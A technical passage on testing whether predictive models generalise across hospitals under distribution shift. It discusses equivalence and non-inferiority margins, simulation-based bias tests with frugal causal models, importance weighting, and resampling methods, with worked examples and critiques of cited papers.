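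The analyst must fix the margin before seeing the results. In the example with 10,000 patients per hospital, the 90% interval ends at 2.7 points, so anyone who has seen it can make the score pass by choosing 3 or fail by choosing 2.5. An analyst who always sets the margin just above the interval will pass every model, and the 5% error rate no longer holds. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) fixed a margin of 0.005 AUROC before computing its results. It gave three reasons: the margin was below any plausibly meaningful difference, about a tenth of the effect under study, and of the same order as the variation between training seeds. Only the first reason directly concerns what a user could tolerate.

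Even a margin fixed in advance suits only some users. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* preregistered a margin of 2 points of accuracy but recommends a smaller one for users who consider a wrong action much worse than a review. Publishing the interval as well as the verdict lets those users apply their own margin.

The reference point also has to stay fixed over time. If a hospital updates its score every year and requires each version's accuracy to be within 3 points of the previous version's, every update could pass while accuracy falls by 2 points a year, or 10 points over five years. Axelsson calls the same problem in drug trials "biocreep". Comparing every version with the original would prevent it.

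### How many training runs does equivalence need?

Variation between training runs also limits claims that two training methods perform equally well. Knopov and Shvai's framework, published in October 2026, applies TOST with each independently trained run as one observation. Its measure is the AUROC of a run on the test set, whose variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sigma^2 + \bar v.$$

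The seed-level variance $\sigma^2$ comes from retraining with a new seed, and the item-level variance $\bar v$ comes from the sampling of test cases. With $n$ runs per method, the standard error of the difference between methods is $\sqrt{2(\sigma^2 + \bar v)/n}$, and the number of runs needed for power $\pi$ if the methods are truly equal is

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2}}{\delta}\right)^2 (\sigma^2 + \bar v).$$

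Knopov and Shvai apply this to an earlier experiment by Knopov, which trained an image model twice with each of two methods. The mean AUROCs differed by only 0.006, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, far outside the margin of 0.01, and the TOST p-value was 0.33. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.008. With that much variation, two runs per method have roughly a 3% chance of showing equivalence even if the methods are identical.

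For 80% power at the 5% level, the formula gives 11 runs per method, or 12 after a correction for small samples. Halving the margin to 0.005 raises the number to 45. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, the original margin would require about 42 runs per method. These numbers are rough because a variance estimated from two runs per method is very imprecise.

Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, followed by a separate experiment with at least five. They tested this on a collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seed. When they used the pilot's variance directly in the formula, the experiments showed equivalence in only 60% to 66% of trials, not the intended 80%. Using the upper 80% confidence bound for the variance raised this to 78% to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. Even then, a short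 pilot can miss rare runs that fail completely.

On some tasks, results vary too much between runs for a tight margin to be practical. On a language task where accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, showing equivalence within 1 point would take 636 runs per method. On a more stable task, accuracy differed by 0.4 points between two learning rates across 25 matched pairs of runs, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. Because the whole interval is below 1 point, the two learning rates were equivalent within that margin, even though their results differed.

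If every run uses the same test set, the observed variance between runs already includes the relevant item-level noise, so adding $\bar v$ would count it twice. For one task, this mistake would raise the number of runs required per method from 5 to 20. A conclusion based on a single shared test set applies only to that test set.

Comparing domains needs more care, because the framework was designed to compare methods. When two methods share a test set, unusually hard cases lower both scores, so much of the effect cancels in the difference between them. It doesn't cancel between the source and target domains, because their test cases are different. With 1,000 patients per hospital and accuracies near 90%, if every run makes mistakes on the same patients, the standard error of the drop in accuracy will stay near 1.4 points however many runs the researcher trains.

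## Can simulated domains show whether a learning method generalises?

A hospital can compare a predicted length of stay with the actual one, but it can't check the predicted effect of a treatment this way, because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared without it. An analyst can instead simulate both domains, so that the true effect is known, and check whether models trained in the simulated source domain recover it in the simulated target domain. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues have developed a formal test of this kind.

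In their notation, $z$ stands for a patient's inputs and $x$ for the treatment, which is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Each patient has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, the outcome with the treatment, and $Y(0)$, the outcome without it. At most one of them ever happens. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between them over a whole domain,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

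and $\tau(z)$ is the mean difference among patients with inputs $z$.

The average effect can change between hospitals even if $\tau(z)$ doesn't. Suppose a drug shortens the stay by 1 day for patients under 70 and by 3 days for older ones. The average effect is then 1.4 days in hospital A, where 80% of patients are under 70, and 2.2 days in hospital B, where 40% are. A model that has learned $\tau(z)$ from hospital A's patients should predict an average effect of 2.2 days in hospital B.

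### Building a domain with a known effect

Most simulations start with a formula for the outcome given the inputs. The average effect in the target domain then depends on how the inputs are distributed there, and often has no simple expression. In *Parameterizing and Simulating from Causal Models*, Evans and Didelez (2021) instead use a frugal parameterization, which first fixes the causal effect of interest and then builds the rest of the model around it.

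A frugal model has three parts. The first is the marginal distribution of each potential outcome, meaning its distribution over all patients in the domain. The second is the joint distribution of the inputs and the treatment. The third describes how the outcome depends on the inputs, usually with a copula when the variables are continuous. *Marginal Causal Flows for Validation and Inference* (2024) explains that this division lets the analyst specify each part without restricting the others.

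A copula is a joint distribution of ranks. To get a patient's rank on a variable, the analyst evaluates that variable's CDF at the patient's value, so someone older than 90% of patients has an age rank of 0.9. A copula might make high age ranks tend to go with low outcome ranks, but it contains no information about what the ages or outcomes are. The outcome density given the inputs is then

$$p_{Y(x)\mid Z}(y \mid z) = p_{Y(x)}(y)\; c\big(F_{Y(x)}(y) \mid F_{Z_1}(z_1), \ldots, F_{Z_D}(z_D)\big).$$

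The factor $c$ raises or lowers the density of each outcome according to the ranks of the $D$ inputs. It equals 1 everywhere if the outcome doesn't depend on the inputs.

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues compute every rank, including those of source patients, from the target domain's distributions. Averaging the formula over the target inputs then gives exactly the marginal distribution $p_{Y(x)}$ that the analyst chose, so the true average effect in the target domain is known. The same formula generates the source outcomes, so the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is the same in both domains. The marginal distribution in the source domain generally has no simple form.

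For example, suppose ages in hospital B are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The analyst gives the health score $Y(x)$ a normal distribution with a mean of $1 + 2x$ and a standard deviation of 1, where $x = 1$ means treated. The analyst then links age and score with a Gaussian copula, which has the dependence pattern of a joint normal distribution, and sets the correlation to −0.6. A treated 80-year-old then has an expected score of $3 - 0.6 = 2.4$. The mean score under treatment is exactly 3 in hospital B, and 3.6 in hospital A if its patients have a mean age of 60 and the same standard deviation.

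The source inputs must lie within the range of the target inputs. If hospital A treats children and hospital B doesn't, every child from hospital A has an age rank of 0 among hospital B's patients, so the copula contains no useful information about them.

### From simulated patients to a p-value

For a benchmark based on real records, the analyst fits the three parts of the frugal model to the target data. From the source data, the analyst uses only the inputs and treatments. The test of a method that predicts means then works as follows:

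1. Simulate $N_A$ source patients, with outcomes from the model fitted to the target domain.
2. Train the method on them.
3. Simulate the inputs and treatments of $N_B$ target patients.
4. Predict their outcomes and compute the average treatment effect $\hat\tau_b$ from the predictions.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 $B$ times. Let $\bar\tau$ be the mean of the estimates and $s$ their standard deviation, and compute
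$$t = \frac{\bar\tau - \tau}{s/\sqrt{B}}.$$

A $t$-test gives the p-value. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues call the repetitions bootstraps because each one draws new data from a fitted model. In the first version of the paper, they wrote out the null hypothesis that the expected estimate equals the true value, which means that the learning procedure has no bias in its estimate of the average effect.

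For distributional regression, the analyst also draws $N_Y$ outcomes from the distribution predicted for each simulated target patient. For each treatment, the analyst then pools the draws from all $B$ repetitions and uses a KS test to compare them with the known marginal distribution.

### Results on synthetic data

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues tested six methods with default settings. Four of them combined a T-learner or an S-learner with either engression or BART. A T-learner trains separate models for treated and untreated patients, and an S-learner trains one model with the treatment as an input. Engression is the distributional method that adds noise to the inputs, and BART adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The other two methods were a causal forest, which uses trees to find groups of patients who respond differently to treatment, and TARNet, a neural network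 that learns one representation of the inputs for both treatment groups.

The synthetic domains had two independent inputs and a treatment assigned at random to half of the patients. One input had a rank correlation of 0.1 with the outcome, and the other had 0.9. In the source domain, both inputs followed a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 1. In the target domain, the shape was 2 in Setting 1 and 4 in Setting 2, which raised the mean of each input from 1 to 2 in Setting 1 and to 4 in Setting 2. Setting 2 is a large shift because only about 2.5% of source patients, or about five in a training sample of 200, exceed the target median of the more strongly correlated input. Each test used 200 training cases, 50 test cases and 200 bootstraps, and the researchers repeated it 50 times.

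If a method is unbiased, its 50 p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The paper describes the p-values of the T-learners as uniform. They were generally smaller in Setting 2 than in Setting 1, and TARNet did badly. S-engression also did worse in Setting 2 on the KS test. With 50 or 100 inputs and the smaller shift, the median p-value was between 0.4 and 0.55 for both T-learners and about 0.15 for the causal forest. It was below $10^{-16}$ for S-engression and below $10^{-29}$ for TARNet.

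The design makes these comparisons less informative than they look, although the paper does not discuss this. The marginal distribution of $Y(x)$ is normal with mean $1 + 2x$ and variance 1, and the copula is the same with and without treatment. The effect is therefore exactly 2 for every patient, as it is at every age in the example with the health score. A researcher could ignore the inputs, subtract the mean outcome of the untreated source patients from that of the treated ones, and get an unbiased estimate of the effect in both domains. The methods that failed therefore failed on a problem that a simple difference in means can solve. The experiment does not test whether the methods can learn how an effect varies between patients and apply this to a new population.

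One synthetic experiment checks the test itself. The researchers gave both domains normal inputs with mean 1 and variance 1, so that linear regression had the correct form. Linear regression's p-values were roughly uniform, as they should be for an unbiased method. They stayed high when the target inputs followed $N(3, 2)$, while S-engression and S-BART got worse. This is good evidence that the $t$-test doesn't reject unbiased methods too often. But 50 repetitions are too few to measure the type I error precisely, because a true rate of 5% could produce anywhere from zero to about six rejections.

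### Results on the infant-health data

The researchers also used data based on the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised experiment from 1985 to 1988 on how home visits affected infants' cognitive test scores. The dataset has 747 infants, 25 inputs and 1,000 sets of simulated outcomes. The researchers picked 50 of these sets at random. They multiplied one input by 1.5 in the target domain and left the others unchanged. They then fitted a frugal model with gamma-distributed outcomes, which makes the effect vary between infants. For each set, they used 1,000 training cases, 200 test cases and 200 bootstraps.

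The table gives the share of the 50 trials in which the p-value exceeded 0.05. In the last column, the probability of treatment depended on three of the inputs.

| Method | Random treatment | Treatment dependent on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| T-engression | 24% | 8% |
| S-engression | 18% | 6% |
| S-BART | 12% | 8% |
| Causal forest | 12% | 6% |
| T-BART | 12% | 6% |
| TARNet | 0% | 0% |

An unbiased method would give a p-value above 0.05 in about 95% of trials, but every method failed in most trials. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues conclude that the two engression methods generalised better than the others in the randomised setting, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. T-engression passed in 12 of 50 trials (24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%), and T-BART passed in 12% (about 6% to 24%). The claim that T-learners consistently outperform S-learners also doesn't hold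 here, because T-BART tied with S-BART in one column and did slightly worse in the other.

### Rejections without a shift

A rejection shows that a method is biased in the target domain, but the method may be just as biased in the source domain. TARNet's p-values on the infant-health data were also very small when the researchers left the inputs unchanged. Its 0% isn't evidence that it fails to generalise, because it had already failed in the domain it was trained for.

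The same thing happened in a synthetic experiment with no shift, in which the researchers changed the outcome distribution from normal to gamma. They tested eight methods, including linear regression as an S-learner and a T-learner, and the median p-value was below $10^{-6}$ for all eight. They take this as a sign that the test can detect a linear model's failure when the true relationship is curved. But when treatment is random and the domains are identical, linear regression gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the average effect even if the relationship is curved. Median p-values around $10^{-11}$ are hard to reconcile with this, so the set-up may have differed from its description, or the reference value may have been slightly wrong.

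An analyst who wants to attribute bias to the shift needs to run the simulation with and without the shift and compare the biases. Comparing the p-values is not enough, because they also depend on how much the estimates vary.

### More simulations, smaller p-values

The $t$-test's sample here consists of bootstraps, so the analyst can detect smaller differences by running as many as the computer allows. In a study of real patients, the number of patients limits how small a difference the test can detect. With 200 bootstraps, the test rejects at the 5% level when the mean estimate is at least about 0.14 standard deviations from the truth, and with 2,000 this threshold falls to 0.044. If a method's observed bias is 0.1 standard deviations, the p-value is about 0.16 with 200 bootstraps and less than 0.00001 with 2,000, even though the method and the domains are the same.

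Few flexible methods have a bias of exactly zero, since most deliberately smooth their estimates to reduce noise. With enough bootstraps, a test for zero bias would therefore reject nearly all of them. Researchers in other fields have objected to significance tests on simulations, including White, Rassweiler and colleagues in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. Troitzsch argues in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically* that the size of an effect matters much more than whether it exists. The same applies to bias, so the analyst could report its estimated size with a confidence interval, which more bootstraps would only make narrower.

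The test also favours noisy methods, because it divides the bias by the variation between runs. Suppose the true effect is 2 and each method is run on 200 bootstraps. A method whose estimates average 2.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has $t = 2.8$ and a p-value of about 0.005. Another method's estimates average 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1, so single estimates often fall below 1 or above 3. Its $t$ is 0.7 and its p-value about 0.48. The test rejects the first method, although a hospital that trains a model once would be much better off with it.

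In Setting 2, the p-values of T-BART and T-engression got worse once the training sample exceeded 100 cases. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. A simpler explanation may be that larger training samples make the estimates more precise, so the test detects a bias that was already there. If the bias stays at 0.05 and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as the training sample grows fourfold, the p-value falls from about 0.16 to 0.005. Plotting the bias and the standard deviation against the training size would show which explanation is right.

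### Pooled draws in the KS test

The KS test has a related problem with its sample size. In the synthetic experiments, 200 bootstraps with 50 test cases and 50 outcome draws per case give 500,000 draws, or about 250,000 for each treatment. If the draws were independent, the 5% critical value would be $1.358/\sqrt{250{,}000} = 0.0027$. They are not independent, because all 50 draws for one case come from the same predicted distribution, and all predictions in one bootstrap come from the same trained model.

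Even perfect models would fail this test. The inputs explain about 84% of the variance of the outcome in the synthetic data, so draws for the same patient are very similar. At the median of the distribution, 250,000 such draws give about the same precision as 8,000 independent ones. The gap at the median has a standard error of about 0.0056, twice the critical value of 0.0027, and the largest gap over the whole distribution would almost always exceed the critical value. Real methods would do worse because errors in each trained model add to the dependence between draws.

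The paper does not state the sample size behind its KS p-values, so readers cannot tell how badly this affected them. One remedy is to keep a single draw per bootstrap for each treatment, which gives 200 independent draws and a valid test with a critical value of about 0.096. Another is to keep all the draws and resample whole bootstraps to see how much the KS distance varies.

### Results with a margin

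De Vassimon Manela and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show how badly a method fails, so they also tried TOST, an equivalence test made of two one-sided tests. Its margins were 0.1 and 0.2, or 5% and 10% of the true effect. In this test, a small p-value is evidence in a method's favour. The table gives the median p-values.

| Method | Setting 1, margin 0.1 | Setting 1, margin 0.2 | Setting 2, margin 0.1 | Setting 2, margin 0.2 |
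|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causal forest | 0.0002 | <0.0001 | 0.0016 | <0.0001 |
| S-BART | 0.0004 | <0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.0080 |
| T-BART | 0.0049 | <0.0001 | 0.0045 | 0.027 |
| S-engression | 0.081 | <0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.0014 |
| T-engression | 0.023 | <0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.048 |

In the linear-model check, both linear regressions had median p-values below 0.0000001 with a margin of 0.1, as one would expect of unbiased methods.

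The result for S-BART in Setting 2 depends on the choice of null hypothesis. The paper reports that the test of equality rejects S-BART at the 5% level despite its low squared error, but the method's median TOST p-value is below 0.01 with either margin. Both results can be correct, because a bias can be real but smaller than the margin.

This undermines the paper's advice to discard methods that fail the test of equality and then choose the remaining method with the lowest squared error. That procedure would discard S-BART for a bias of less than 5% of the effect. It would keep T-engression, whose p-values for equality the paper describes as uniform, even though T-engression's median TOST p-value of 0.11 in Setting 2 means that its bias could exceed 0.1. The procedure treats a non-rejection as a pass, although the paper says that a non-rejection indicates only insufficient evidence of failure.

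Some numbers for Setting 2 can't be right. Widening the margin can only lower a TOST p-value from the same runs, but the medians for S-BART and T-BART are higher with a margin of 0.2 than with 0.1. In Setting 1, doubling the margin lowered the median by a factor of more than 1,000 for every method except TARNet. New random runs are unlikely to explain the increases in Setting 2, so it would be unwise to rely on that setting's results until someone reproduces them.

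The Setting 1 medians also show roughly how much the estimates vary. The fall in the p-values between the two margins implies standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.045, and so a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.6 between bootstraps. Even for a method that passes TOST, a single estimate of an effect of 2 would often be wrong by half a point, because both tests concern the average over many trained models.

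### When the average effect is right and the individual effects are wrong

A method can also predict the right average effect while predicting the wrong effect for every patient. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues accept this, but argue that it is not a serious limitation because the errors would have to cancel exactly. Among the distributions for which the individual predictions are wrong, those with exact cancellation form a set of measure zero, so a distribution picked at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being one of them. They compare this to the faithfulness assumption in causal discovery, which rules out causal influences that exactly cancel. They say their experiments suggest such cases are rare, but concede that finite samples would require a stronger assumption.

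A counterexample, which is not from the paper, shows the limits of this defence. Suppose the only input $z$ follows a standard normal distribution in the target domain, and the true effect of the treatment is $z$, so the treatment helps patients with positive values and harms those with negative ones. The model predicts an effect of $-z$, so it recommends the treatment only to patients it would harm. The true and predicted average effects are both zero, so the $t$-test will not reject more often than chance, however many bootstraps the analyst runs.

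The KS test can fail in the same way. Let $Y(0)$ be standard normal whatever the value of $z$, and let $Y(1)$ be normal with mean $z$ and variance 1. The model gets $Y(0)$ right but predicts a mean of $-z$ for $Y(1)$. Because $z$ is symmetric about zero, the true and predicted marginal distributions of $Y(1)$ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 2.

If the mean of $z$ is $m$ instead of zero, the average effects are $m$ and $-m$ and no longer match, so the measure-zero argument is correct to this extent. But a test can't detect arbitrarily small differences. With 200 bootstraps and a standard deviation of 0.5 between them, it would reject only about one time in five at $m = 0.02$. Under TOST with a margin of 0.1, the model would count as equivalent for any $m$ between −0.05 and 0.05, which is an interval of target domains with nonzero measure. More bootstraps would only make the conclusion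 of equivalence more certain.

Many training methods also make errors cancel, so cancellation is less of a coincidence than the argument assumes. For example, linear regression with an intercept makes the errors average exactly zero over the training cases. Suppose the true effect is $2 + z$ and a model predicts 2 for everyone, which is correct on average in a source domain where $z$ has a mean of zero. If $z$ varies more in the new domain but its mean is still zero, the average effect stays at 2 and the model passes, although its errors for individual patients have grown.

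The frugal parameterization partly solves this problem by letting the analyst fix the outcome distribution for subgroups defined by a few important inputs and use those distributions as the reference. In the counterexample, the true average effect among patients with positive $z$ is 0.80 and the predicted effect is −0.80, a difference any reasonable test would detect.

Simulation also allows a more direct check. Marginal targets were used because tests given many inputs have little power, which is mainly a problem when the analyst sees only noisy outcomes. In a simulated domain, the analyst has specified the whole distribution of outcomes given the inputs, and so can calculate the true $\tau(z)$ for every simulated patient and compare it with the predicted effect. This gives the average squared error of the individual predictions, which is 4 in the counterexample. The analyst can estimate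 this error as precisely as needed and compare it with a margin fixed in advance.

### How far the simulation resembles the hospitals

The verdict also depends on the dependence structure the analyst chooses. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues ran one experiment with a Clayton copula, which makes the dependence stronger among low ranks than among high ones, and another with a Gaussian copula, keeping the marginal distributions and the strength of the dependence the same. T-engression's median p-value was about 0.005 with the Clayton copula and 0.03 with the Gaussian one. A hospital therefore has to check that its copula fits its data, or repeat the test with several plausible copulas. A vine copula, which builds the joint distribution from pairs of variables, is more flexible. Fitting one to 200 cases on a laptop took about 10 seconds with 25 variables and about 10 minutes with 200 variables.

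Whichever copula is used, the procedure cannot detect a difference between domains in how the outcome depends on the inputs, because it generates source outcomes from the target domain's outcome model and never uses the real source outcomes. If home visits help infants in one country more than similar infants in another, perhaps because the visitors are better trained, the simulated source data will not show this difference. A method could therefore recover the effect in every simulation and still give the wrong answer when trained on the real source data.

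## Can labelled source data be reweighted to test error in the target domain?

Unlike the frugal simulation, importance weighting uses hospital A's real outcomes, and it can estimate how often a model would be wrong in hospital B before hospital B has any outcomes. Under covariate shift, hospital A's labelled patients differ from hospital B's only in their mix of inputs, so the analyst corrects the mix by giving more weight to the kinds of patient that are more common in hospital B.

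### The weighted average

The weight is the density ratio, $\rho(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. To see why it works, write the target risk as an integral:

$$R_T(f) = \iint \ell(f(x), y)\, p_T(y \mid x)\, p_T(x)\, dy\, dx.$$

Covariate shift lets us replace $p_T(y \mid x)$ with $p_S(y \mid x)$, and $p_T(x)$ equals $\rho(x)\,p_S(x)$. Therefore

$$R_T(f) = \iint \ell(f(x), y)\, \rho(x)\, p_S(y \mid x)\, p_S(x)\, dy\, dx = \mathbb{E}_S[\rho(X)\,\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

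Suppose 80% of hospital A's patients are under 70, compared with 40% of hospital B's, and age is the only input that matters. Hospital A's younger patients get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and its older ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 25% of older ones, its error rate is 13% in hospital A, and the weighted average over hospital A's patients gives 19% for hospital B.

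The analyst can also test the null hypothesis of equal risk, because the change in risk is the source average of $(\rho(X) - 1)\,\ell(f(X), Y)$. With 1,000 held-out patients from hospital A, the estimated rise of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.5, so the test rejects equal risk without any outcomes from hospital B. The hospital can compare the 90% interval, 3.6 to 8.4 points, with its margin.

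The derivation requires overlap, meaning that $p_S(x)$ is positive wherever $p_T(x)$ is, so every kind of patient in hospital B must also occur in hospital A. The frugal simulation has the opposite requirement, that source inputs lie within the range of target inputs. Suppose 10% of hospital B's patients are over 90 and hospital A treats nobody of that age. If the weighted error rate for the rest is 15%, the error rate in hospital B could be between 13.5% and 23.5%. Weighting also fails if similar patients have different outcomes in the two hospitals, and a test on hospital A's data cannot detect such a difference.

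### What the weights cost

A weighted average is less precise than an ordinary one, because a few heavily weighted patients can dominate it. If the weights average 1 and the loss is about equally variable for all patients, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_i \rho(x_i)^2}.$$

In the age example, the mean squared weight is $0.8 \times 0.5^2 + 0.2 \times 3^2 = 2$, so 1,000 patients are worth 500.

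The loss is much greater when the inputs differ more. Take a single input that is normal with variance 1 in both domains, with a mean of 0 in the source and $d$ in the target. The density ratio is $\rho(x) = \exp(dx - d^2/2)$, and its mean square in the source domain is

$$\mathbb{E}_S[\rho(X)^2] = e^{-d^2}\,\mathbb{E}_S[e^{2dX}] = e^{-d^2} e^{2d^2} = e^{d^2}.$$

The effective sample size is therefore about $n\,e^{-d^2}$. The table applies this to 1,000 source cases and an error rate of 16%.

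| Shift in the mean, $d$ | Effective sample size | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 779 | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 368 | 1.9 points |
| 1.5 | 105 | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 18 | 8.6 points |

Small shifts in many inputs can together greatly reduce the effective sample size. If ten independent inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of $1000\,e^{-10 \times 0.25}$, or about 82. Real hospitals can differ by more than this. The classifiers described earlier distinguished two hospitals' patients with a mean AUROC of 0.94. For normal populations with equal spread, this corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.2, which would reduce 1,000 cases to an effective sample size of 8.

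The effective sample size computed from the observed weights can also be too high. At $d = 2$, half of the mean squared weight comes from source cases with an input above 4, and about 97% of samples of 1,000 contain no such case. The computed value will then usually be well above 18. A moderate value is therefore only limited reassurance for a hospital, though a low one is still a warning.

### Capping the largest weights

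A common remedy is to truncate the weights, replacing $\rho(x)$ with $\min\{\rho(x), \tau\}$ for some cap $\tau$. At $d = 2$, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 18 to about 154. It also removes 28% of the total weight, all from patients with inputs above 2.15, where the density ratio exceeds 10.

Suppose the model is wrong for 30% of patients above that point and 10% of those below it. The true error rate in the target domain is 18.8%. If the analyst truncates the weights and divides by their new sum, the expected estimate is 14.4%. The standard error falls from about 11 percentage points to 3, so for a sample of 1,000 the biased estimate will usually be closer to the truth. But collecting more source data will not remove the bias unless the analyst raises the cap as the sample grows.

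Truncation usually makes the model look better than it is. It reduces the weight on patients whom the source domain underrepresents, and a model trained on source data will often do worst on those patients. In a non-inferiority test, this bias could lead the hospital to accept a model it should reject.

### Estimating the density ratio

The analyst seldom knows the density ratio but can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. One method is to train a classifier to predict which hospital a patient came from, using equal numbers of patients from each. If it gives a patient a probability $c$ of coming from hospital B, the estimated ratio is $c/(1-c)$. This estimate is very sensitive to errors in $c$ when $c$ is near 1. A probability of 98% gives a weight of 49, and 99% gives 99, so an error of one percentage point can double a patient's influence.

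Other methods estimate the weights directly. Kernel mean matching, for example, chooses weights so that functions in a large class have similar averages over the weighted source inputs and the target inputs. Hou and Xia describe several such methods as compatible with their test, but their theory assumes that the ratio is known. They leave open how errors in the ratio affect a test's validity.

### Resampling source cases and applying an ordinary test

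Importance weighting is simplest for averages over single patients. For AUROC, an analyst can weight each pair of patients by the product of their density ratios, but then needs a new formula for the standard error. Other statistics may have no obvious weighted version. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, avoid these problems by using the weights to resample the source data so that the sample resembles the target domain. The analyst can then apply any test designed for target data.

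One of their applications is choosing between two trained models. Let $S(D, f)$ be the score of model $f$ on a test set $D$, such as its AUROC. The null hypothesis is that model 1 does no better than model 2 in the target domain:

$$H_0: \mathbb{E}_T[S(D, f_1) - S(D, f_2)] \leq 0.$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the density ratio for each of the $n$ labelled source cases, which must be separate from the training data.
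2. Draw $m$ cases with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their ratios.
3. If any case appears twice, discard the whole draw and start again.
4. Apply the ordinary test to the $m$ cases, as though they were labelled cases from the target domain.

Thams and colleagues prove that the probability of rejection, and so both type I error and power, approaches that of the same test on $m$ real target cases. The proof requires the squared density ratio to have a finite mean, and $m$ to grow without limit but more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. A larger resample can use up the source cases that are typical of the target domain and then have to include unsuitable ones. This restriction on the growth of $m$ is sometimes stricter than necessary, but no resampling scheme can do without it in general. If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, there are cases where the null hypothesis is true and the probability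 of rejecting it approaches 1.

The small resample makes this an imprecise way to test an average loss. With 10,000 source cases, the resample has $\sqrt{n} = 100$ cases, which gives a 16% error rate a standard error of 3.7 points. At $d = 1$, a weighted average over all 10,000 cases has a standard error of 0.6 points. Resampling is therefore most useful for statistics that are hard to weight.

If the density ratio has a known upper limit $M$, rejection sampling can retain many more cases. The analyst keeps each source case with probability $\rho(x)/M$, and the retained cases are an exact random sample from the target domain. In the age example, $M$ is 3, so the analyst keeps every older patient and about one in six younger patients. From 1,000 patients this leaves about 333, of whom 60% are 70 or older, as in hospital B. The ordinary test keeps any type I error guarantee it has, even in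 small samples.

Thams and colleagues also give a finite-sample bound on the type I error for unbounded ratios, but it is very loose. For a test at the 5% level with $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 1$, the bound is about 16% even when the resample has only 10 cases. They find that larger resamples often work in practice, and suggest gradually increasing the resample size $m$ and checking whether the resampled data still fit the intended target distribution.

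Density ratios need to be estimated very accurately, because the probability of drawing a particular resample depends on the product of its $m$ ratios. If each of 100 ratios is 1% too high, the product is 2.7 times its true value. The guarantee still holds in large samples if the analyst estimates the ratio on separate data and the relative error shrinks fast enough compared with $m$.

In their first simulation, Thams and colleagues generated 10,000 cases in which two variables were related only through a third. They used weights to construct a target domain without that link and tested whether the two variables were independent there. At the 5% level, the test rejected independence about 5% of the time when the resample size $m$ was small, and even when it was moderately above 100. With much larger resamples, it rejected too often. This supports the theory about the resample size, although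 the simulation tested independence, not prediction error.

### Simulating the missing outcomes

Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, estimate prediction error without using a density ratio or testing a null hypothesis. They assume that the analyst knows the inputs of the target cases, and simulate the missing outcomes from a parametric model fitted to the source data.

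The quantity they estimate concerns a learning procedure. It keeps the training inputs fixed and averages over the outcomes that those training cases could have had. Each set of outcomes would produce a different model, and the estimand is the average error of these models at the target inputs. The direct version of the method works as follows:

1. Fit a parametric model to the source data.
2. Use it to simulate new outcomes for both the source inputs and the target inputs.
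3. Refit the model to the simulated source outcomes.
4. Compute the refitted model's average loss on the simulated target outcomes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the results.

A second version starts from an estimate of the error at the training inputs and uses the simulations only to estimate how much larger the error is at the target inputs.

For ordinary least squares, Xu and Tibshirani prove that both versions are unbiased if the linear model is correct and the target inputs have a mean of zero. The expected squared error is

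$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\text{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\hat\Sigma$ contains the average squares and products of the training inputs, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the target inputs. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose there are 100 training cases and ten uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, and that $\sigma^2 = 1$. The expected error is 1.1 in a target domain like the source, and 1.4 if the variance of every input rises to 4.

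The formula gives an answer even where the two domains hardly overlap, because the linear model extrapolates. This is an advantage over importance weighting if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the simulated outcomes are wrong too, and the method cannot detect this because it never compares predictions with real outcomes where the model extrapolates. For example, a hospital that simulated its patients' deaths from the score it wanted to check would be assuming that the score was correct.

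In simulations with a linear model, 100 training cases and ten inputs, Xu and Tibshirani moved the mean of every input from 0 to 2 and increased the spread. They compared their method with cross-validation, which ignores the shift because it repeatedly trains on part of the source data and tests on the rest. The table gives the difference between the estimated and the true error, relative to the mean true error.

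| Method | Average difference | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 77% | 77% |
| Direct simulation | 6% | 47% |
| Simulation of the increase | 7% | 47% |

The two columns match for cross-validation because its estimates were almost always wrong in the same direction. The simulation methods were nearly right on average, but a typical single estimate was still off by almost half the true error. Their advantage over cross-validation was smaller for logistic regression with 50 inputs, where the average difference was 54% for cross-validation and 37% and 23% for the two simulation methods. When Xu and Tibshirani gave about a fifth of the inputs a quadratic effect that the logistic model left out, no method came close to the true error under covariate shift.

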